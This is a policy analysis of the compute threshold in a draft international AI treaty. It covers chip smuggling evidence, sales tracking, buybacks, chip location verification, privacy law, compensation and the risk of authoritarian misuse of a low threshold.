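Smuggling is the best available evidence of how well governments track chips today. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers still moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing capacity and enough for 41,000 clusters of 16 H100s.

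Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first collected indictments and press investigations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that had left legal channels, and scaled that total up to account for undetected smuggling. It then estimated sales on the Chinese grey market from the number of sellers and how much each one sold. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that gets detected, which Epoch AI guessed at about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly from studies of tax evasion. The allegations are also mostly unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

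Other evidence suggests a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 online listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Among sellers who stated their stock, those selling cards had about 400 chips on average and those selling servers had about 1,200, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

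Few small shipments appear in this record. Epoch AI lists 12 cases of diversion covering about 157,000 chips, and two cases account for 130,000. Only two involve fewer than 100 chips: a merchant in Shenzhen with 60 and a student with six. Yet in 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 sellers, many with dozens of chips a month. If 70 sellers each moved 24 a month, that would be about 20,000 a year. Some of those chips probably came from the large schemes, so the comparison overstates unrecorded small-scale smuggling. C4ADS (2026) found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of about $13.4 million, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

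Recent prosecutions show how buyers can get around sales records by naming false customers. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that he gave manufacturers papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then had the servers sent on to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100s, at about $7.6 million. If each server held the usual eight, that was 216 chips, more than 13 times MIRI's line. Investigators had a purchase order, a packing list, bank records and an email in which an alleged accomplice wrote that all 27 had gone to China. But the alleged scheme ran from 2023 to 2024, as The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports, so it had ended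 about two years before the arrest. Sixteen H100s could pass the draft's cap on further training of an existing model in less than two years.

Sales records also depend on honest sellers. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 Nvidia B300 servers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says that the prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure and that the accused included employees of the server maker Super Micro. In March, US prosecutors separately charged a Super Micro co-founder with diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips. He pleaded not guilty.

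These smuggling cases are a somewhat unfair test of how well a treaty would work. Reselling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so the smugglers had to deceive only one side. A treaty would commit both governments to looking for smuggled chips, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. The cases are a much better guide to chips that already exist, because many of those have been sold through false buyers and a treaty couldn't correct the paperwork from 2023.

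### Sales tracking, rewards and buybacks

Tracking sales is the least intrusive way to watch small owners. Under the threshold of 1 H100-equivalent in MIRI's notes, a shop would record a sale of three RTX 4090s but not a sale of one RTX 5090. To catch a buyer who went to three shops for one card each, the authorities would have to add up purchases across sellers. US banks have dealt with the same tactic for decades. They report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime.

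Even at a low line, inspectors should be able to track new chips from the factory to clusters of any size, because few companies are involved in making them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Old chips are harder to track, but Scher and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at typically a few years, so the untracked stock should shrink. Some may stay in use longer, as the University of Sydney was still using V100s seven years after their launch.

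MIRI's team decided against registering every H100-class chip partly because it expected few loose chips to be unaccounted for once governments had catalogued the clusters. That looks optimistic, because the team writes in the same draft that smugglers had probably already taken 100,000 to a million H100s into China.

Informants could fill some of the gap. The draft offers them legal protection and asylum, and its notes mention paying them. If a government paid a tenth of the hardware's value, someone who reported 17 H100s would earn about $50,000 at 2025 prices, which might well tempt a technician who had just lost a job. Payments would do little to expose a cluster used only by its owner. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might see such payments to its citizens as bribes to betray it. That objection is strong when a foreign government or the international body pays, but weak when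 a government pays its own residents to report private owners, as the United States already does for tax fraud.

Buybacks are the friendliest option for owners and probably the most expensive. On the rough Pareto estimate, owners with 16 to 100 H100-equivalents hold about 700,000 in total. Buying them all at the 2025 price of a new H100 would cost about $21 billion. Second-hand chips would cost less, and many owners would rather keep theirs in a monitored facility than sell. Extending the offer to owners with 8 to 16 would add about $8 billion.

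### Lowering the line in stages

Governments could start with a high line and lower it as inspectors learned to find smaller clusters, as in the staged alternative in MIRI's notes. This would send the first inspectors where most of the chips are and spare small owners until governments were ready to inspect them.

MIRI sees a drawback in consolidating chips in stages, which is that it gives more time to hide them. Eight-GPU servers are heavy but portable, and a company with 500 chips could move them all in a few truckloads. This matters most for clusters of a few hundred to a few thousand chips, which are small enough to move quickly and large enough to be dangerous. It matters less for clusters of about 16 chips, because the draft's timetable already allows two years to find the smallest clusters. A state that planned to cheat could also hide chips during the negotiations, before any stage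 began.

Staging only the relocation of hardware would remove much of the risk. On the first day, governments could copy every distributor's sales records, freeze bulk transfers and require owners above the threshold of 16 to register. They could then move the hardware, starting with large sites and ending with small ones. An owner who moved servers to a hidden site in the meantime would have to explain why registered chips were missing. Chips recorded under false buyers would still escape, as they would under any timetable.

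The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which MIRI cites as a precedent for acting in stages, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them fairly reliably. Underground tests could be mistaken for earthquakes, and checking a suspicious tremor could require a visit to the site. American negotiators wanted about seven visits a year and the Soviet Union offered two or three, so the treaty did not cover underground tests. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and a 1996 treaty that would ban them entirely has still not taken effect.

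Following the test ban precedent directly would put the international line near 10,000 H100-equivalents and leave smaller clusters alone until detection improved. The test ban's gap was tolerable because both sides already had nuclear weapons, and another underground test changed little. But it also let both countries move their testing underground and continue for decades. Under MIRI's limits the gap would be far more serious, because 10,000 H100s can complete a banned run in a little over a day.

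Two lines would fit the evidence better than one. Governments could hold each other to the higher line, set at the size where foreign inspectors and satellites have a fair chance of catching a violation. Below it, each government would enforce the line of 16 at home and let the international body audit samples of its sales records, as Scher and colleagues suggest for supply-chain data. The audits couldn't prove that no small cluster was missing, but they would show whether a government was seriously looking. A failed audit would also be a better reason for a challenge inspection than one stray server.

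## Privacy and legitimacy under a lower line

A line at 10,000 H100-equivalents would require almost no information about private individuals, since nobody keeps that many chips at home. A line at 16 would cover a few people and many small institutions. If the line were a single gaming card, almost every owner it covered would be a private person, and the authorities would have to learn what people buy and keep at home.

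### Purchase records

For small clusters, the most useful records are suppliers' invoices. Scher and colleagues would have governments collect invoices from the past several years. Most of the buyers would be companies and universities, which have little legal protection for these records. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that it doesn't cover records a customer has handed to a bank. Courts have applied similar reasoning to other business records, so investigators can usually get a supplier's invoices without a search warrant. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects only information about living people, so it doesn't cover a company's order for three servers, except for the name of the person who signed it.

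If the line were set at one gaming card, shops would have to record a name for every sale and send it to a central register. Congress has accepted something similar for cold medicines that criminals can turn into methamphetamine, and since 2006 buyers have had to show identification and sign a logbook. But a 1986 law forbids the federal government to build a central registry from gun dealers' records, so buying a graphics card could put an American on a federal list when buying an ordinary rifle would not.

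European governments could require such a register by law, but they would have to show that it was necessary and proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of almost everybody's communications, partly because it covered people with no connection to serious crime. In 2020 the court allowed blanket retention for a limited period when a country faces a serious threat to its national security. Supporters of a chip register would rely on that exception, and they would have a much better case for recording bulk purchases than for recording every gamer's purchase.

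The register could also leave the country. MIRI's draft requires the international body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, so if a register of French gamers reached the body, both governments would get it. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries without comparable protection, and the Court of Justice has twice struck down data-transfer arrangements with the United States because of American surveillance. A third has been in place since 2023, but the EU has no such arrangement with China. Governments could mostly avoid this problem by keeping names in the country and reporting only totals.

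### Heat and electricity

In 1992 federal agents in Oregon suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana at home under high-powered lamps. From a car across the street, they pointed a thermal imager at his house and found that part of it was unusually hot. They used the scan, along with his electricity bills and informants' tips, to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the scan was itself a search. Police generally need a warrant to learn details of a home with a device the public doesn't commonly use, if they could otherwise have learned those details only by going inside.

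A rack of H100s gives off heat much as the lamps in *Kyllo v. United States* did, so police would need a warrant before scanning a house for one. The ruling gives far less protection to a warehouse. In 1986 the Supreme Court allowed environmental regulators to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. The protection for homes may also weaken, because anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone.

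Electricity records raise a similar issue. Naperville, Illinois, replaced its residents' meters with smart meters that recorded their consumption every 15 minutes, and a group of residents sued. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that collecting the readings was a search, because they can show when people are at home and which appliances they use. But it found the search reasonable, because the city collected the data to run its electricity supply and not to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave the police easier access. Using the data to look for illegal chips would be much closer to what they warned about.

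Household electricity readings are personal data under the GDPR, and in 2009 the Dutch senate refused to make smart meters compulsory, largely over privacy. Scher and colleagues describe electricity data as generally less sensitive than other intelligence sources and therefore easier to share with other countries, which is true of data from an aluminium smelter but not from a home.

Electricity readings would also be least useful for finding single consumer GPUs, where they would intrude most on privacy. The electricity use of 16 H100s would stand out in almost any house, but an RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, less than many portable heaters. Readings every few seconds might distinguish the GPU from a heater, but they would also reveal much more about the household's daily life.

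### Entry to homes

If a government can't find an individual card through records and meters, its remaining options are searching homes and having the chip report itself. American inspectors need a warrant to enter a home without the occupant's consent, even for a routine safety check. However, in a 1967 case about housing inspections, the Supreme Court allowed warrants covering a whole area, based on factors such as the age of its buildings, without evidence against any particular household. The government might seek similar warrants for every address on a register of card buyers. Courts might well refuse, because inspectors would be looking for an illegal possession rather than a safety hazard such as faulty wiring.

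At a large company, the person who reported hidden chips would probably be a technician, but if the line were lowered to a single card, it would be a flatmate or a former partner.

### Chips that report their location

US lawmakers have been debating location checks since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, so it covers exported chips and not those in American homes. The debate still shows how people react to chips that report on their owners.

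Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most widely discussed way to verify a chip's location. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal can't have come from more than about 1,000 kilometres away.

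The original bill would have covered gaming cards because it applied to an export-control category that included the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. inks bill to force geo-tracking tech*. PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs* mocked the idea that China might wield the "ruinous power" of a reader's RTX 4090. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that supporters have emphasised that they always meant the bill to cover only data-centre GPUs, which would mean the first text was badly drafted.

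Later versions of the bill no longer covered gaming cards. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 draft, *Chip Security Act* (2025), would not require location checks for products "not marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which proposed adding the bill to the annual defence act, kept that exemption. The exemption depends on marketing, so it might also apply to powerful workstation cards.

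Both drafts would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. In a note left in the August text, a drafter asks, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" That question is worth settling before anyone extends such a record to private buyers. Both drafts mention privacy only in connection with later, more advanced security features.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated the government's own costs at only $12 million up to 2031. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) offered another version, which begins with a government assessment of possible mechanisms. By July, the bill was expected to go into the Senate's defence act, according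 to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office.

Nvidia opposed government-mandated controls in its chips with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its chief security officer compared them to the Clipper chip, a device the US government promoted in 1993 so that it could decode encrypted telephone calls. A researcher found a serious flaw in it the following year, and the government later dropped the chip.

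The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the text explicitly forbids kill switches. That overstates the clause it quotes, which only bars reading the bill as requiring them. The paper also argues that checking a chip's location by signal delay doesn't enable government surveillance. That is a fair claim for a data centre abroad, since the check reveals little more than which country the chip is in.

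Nvidia has since partly accommodated its critics. In December 2025 it was preparing optional software that could estimate a chip's location, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. China's internet regulator had already questioned the company about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denied. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some overseas AI cloud companies to use its tool, which covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia didn't announce anything similar for gaming cards.

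Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could comply. Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account. An industry association that includes Nvidia had called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence, which comes close to the kill switch Nvidia objects to.

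The main weakness of these checks for a consolidation rule is that they can't show whether chips are in the same place. Locating a chip to within a kilometre would require measuring the delay to within about 10 millionths of a second, and delays on ordinary internet routes vary by far more than that. Seventeen H100s in one office would look much like 17 spread across the same city. The network address from which each chip replied would be more informative, but for a home user it would identify the household's internet connection, and the authorities could also see when the computer was on.

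Scher and colleagues would use location tracking anyway, as a supplement. On the first day, any chip that received a performance or security update would have to accept tracking too. They rate this as somewhat useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, but concede that owners could refuse updates and that it would work better against individuals than against states. Another drawback is that some owners would leave security holes open to avoid being tracked. The draft also lists remote deactivation among possible controls on chips in declared facilities, so it is reasonable to fear kill switches under the treaty, even if the Chip Security Act doesn't require them.

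### Four parts of legitimacy

A rule is legitimate if the people it burdens have good reason to accept it, even if they would rather not. That depends on whether the burden is proportionate to the danger, whether the rule treats similar owners alike, and whether owners are compensated for their losses and have a say in the rule.

| | Line at 16 H100-equivalents | Line at one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
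| Proportion | Reasonable for most companies, harsh for some hospitals and laboratories | Very poor while training takes as much computing as it does now |
| Equal treatment | Small owners move their chips, large ones don't | Depends on the model of card, the internet connection and the police |
| Compensation | Affordable, but the draft doesn't guarantee it | Affordable, but hard to pay to so many people |
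| A say in the rule | The United States and China decide | The same, for far more people |

The two lines differ most in how proportionate their burden is to the danger. Sixteen H100s could break one of the draft's training bans within months, while one RTX 5090 would need years. The higher line covers perhaps 24,000 owners, and the lower one a million or more. Suppose ten owners in each group are secretly training something dangerous, and screening wrongly flags one percent of the innocent owners. Inspectors would visit about 240 innocent owners at the higher line and about 10,000 at the lower one to find at most ten violators. If better algorithms made a single card dangerous, the burden of a one-card line might become proportionate, but inspectors would still make as many visits.

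Both lines would treat people unequally. At 16, the main difference would be who has to move their chips. At one RTX 5090, if the rule looked at each card separately, somebody with two RTX 4090s could be exempt while a neighbour with a single 5090 and less total computing power was not. Owners with fast connections could switch to cloud gaming, while people in rural areas might lose their hobby. Police would also decide which homes to search first, and in some countries they would probably start with people the government already disliked.

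### Compensation

The draft lets governments pay owners but doesn't require them to. For the United States, Scher and colleagues suggest using the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, under which the government may take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, usually the market price. They also say owners would keep title to their chips, which might seem to make payment unnecessary.

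In a 2015 Supreme Court case, raisin growers challenged a federal programme that required them to hand over part of their crop to keep prices up. The court ruled that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation, even though they kept a right to any profit from its sale. A laboratory forced to send its servers away would have a similar argument, though it would keep more of its rights than the growers did, because it could still use the chips over the network.

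Owners who kept their chips at home but could no longer train on them would have a weaker claim to compensation. American courts usually treat limits on use as regulation, and they have often refused compensation even for bans on possession. In 2018 the federal government ordered owners of bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, to destroy them or hand them in without payment. Courts rejected the owners' claims for compensation. The Supreme Court overturned the ban in 2024, but on other grounds.

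Buying a million RTX 5090s would cost about $2 billion at the launch price, or $7.2 billion at late 2026 prices. Either is less than the roughly $21 billion needed to buy all the chips of owners with 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. The main obstacle to a one-card line is making a million separate payments to people who may not want to sell, rather than the total cost. Each country's laws would determine how its owners are treated, so two people with the same card could be treated very differently under one treaty.

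### Who moves the line

In an emergency, the international body's director can lower the line alone for 30 days. After that, the change needs the approval of the governing council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council appoints and can dismiss the director.

The clause is unclear about what happens to newly covered owners. The 120 days for moving chips start when the agreement takes effect, and the draft gives no new period when the line changes. If the director lowered the line to 8 in the treaty's third year, a literal reading would put a hospital with 12 H100s in breach that day. If the change lapsed a month later, the hospital would be compliant again. The draft also doesn't specify whether the director could then reissue the same change.

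The council acts only by consensus, so a lower line would be hard to raise again once approved. Either country could block a return to 16, and every other country would have to accept the result. Scher and colleagues see a benefit in this, because it protects the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it. They also recognise that overzealous officials could impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little or no benefit.

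Owners in Brazil or Germany could ask their governments to object, but those governments would have no vote. They could recommend amendments, which the council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed to them, without ratification by other members. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable all its covered clusters, so leaving wouldn't restore its owners' rights.

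The draft compares its council to the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, but that board has 35 member countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its council recommend technical changes, which take effect only if no member state objects within 90 days. A treaty could borrow that procedure for any cut below 16 and keep the 30-day emergency power for large clusters. Delay would be harmful if somebody had discovered a dangerous new training method, but the police couldn't find every small owner in 30 days anyway.

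### New Zealand's buyback

New Zealand is one example of a government ordering many ordinary people to surrender possessions that had been legal. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons within a month, by 119 votes to 1, and the police ran a compulsory buyback until December. The comparison with AI chips does not come from Scher and colleagues, who don't cite this case.

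The police collected or modified about 61,000 firearms and paid owners about NZ$120 million, including payments for parts. They offered between 25 and 95 percent of a set price, depending on the weapon's condition. Administration cost up to NZ$35 million, almost double the original estimate and about NZ$570 per firearm.

Nobody knows what share of owners complied, because New Zealand licensed gun owners but didn't register most of their guns. Estimates of the number of newly banned firearms ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the police may have collected anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of them. A group representing gun owners put the share at about a third. New Zealand later created a register. A government that wanted to collect gaming cards would face the same uncertainty, and it wouldn't have a list of licensed owners.

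The buyback caused lasting resentment among some gun owners. Many thought they were being punished for somebody else's crime, and others thought the payments were too low. Nicole McKee, who had spoken for gun owners during the buyback, entered parliament in 2020 and became the minister responsible for firearms law in 2023.

Chip owners would have it easier than New Zealand's gun owners in some ways, because they could keep using their hardware remotely and a line at 16 would affect mainly institutions with lawyers and accountants. But New Zealand's ban had almost unanimous support in parliament and followed a widely reported massacre. A one-card line would ask far more people to give something up because of a danger that many of them didn't believe in. Some gun owners also hid their weapons despite the risk of prison, and a graphics card is easier to hide and much harder to recognise as dangerous.

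### Authoritarian risk

Critics of AI treaties worry that governments would use the treaties' machinery for other purposes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported the Naperville residents in court, has long warned that data collected for one purpose tends to be used for others. A list of people with powerful computers would interest tax inspectors, copyright owners and secret police. Owners in China, which is a member of the governing council, would have little protection against such uses.

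Open-source developers have a related objection. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that controls strict enough to stop people from building powerful AI would concentrate power among the few still allowed to build it. That year Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, organised a statement arguing that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can examine it. Many open-source developers write and test their software on gaming cards, so under a one-card line they would have to work in facilities where inspectors could see what they were doing.

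Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse a treaty that centralises AI hardware, monitors training and tracks researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse. If companies keep racing and one of them builds a superintelligence that does what it is told, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A treaty would give societies time to build institutions that could prevent this. Scher and colleagues also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, and suggest limiting the risk of misuse through joint control by several countries, narrow legal powers and transparency.

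This is a strong reply to someone who would prefer no treaty, but it doesn't justify a low line. Governments could prevent most of the race it describes by monitoring large data centres, which reveals very little about private individuals. The draft's safeguards are also weaker than those the reply describes, because two governments control the council and the body must share all its information with both.

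The MIRI team's view on monitoring home computers is close to its critics' view. Its members write that such monitoring is "certainly not morally desirable", whether or not it works, and they would restrict AI research to avoid having to decide whether to do it. But the draft sets no minimum for the line, so the text would allow the council to lower it to one card.

Some people would accept even that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case in The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (2019), which imagines a technology that lets almost anyone destroy a city with household materials. Civilisation might then survive only with extremely intrusive policing, including near-constant surveillance of everyone. Bostrom described the dangers of such a system and didn't recommend building one now.

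The argument from extinction risk is that if a one-card line cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average, which would far outweigh the annoyance of a million gamers. Even a cut of one in 100,000 would save about 80,000 lives on average. People who believe these numbers aren't unreasonable to support the rule.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the rule would reduce the risk at all. The authorities have no good way to find single cards, and the most dangerous owners would try hardest to hide theirs. A one-card line could also increase the risk if voters who accepted inspections of data centres turned against the whole treaty once inspectors came to their homes. The same arithmetic would justify almost any intrusion on the basis of a tiny claimed reduction in risk, so it is a poor guide unless somebody can show how the rule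 would work. The case would be much stronger if a gaming PC could train a catastrophic system, but by then searching every home would probably come too late, because one missed computer would be enough to train one.
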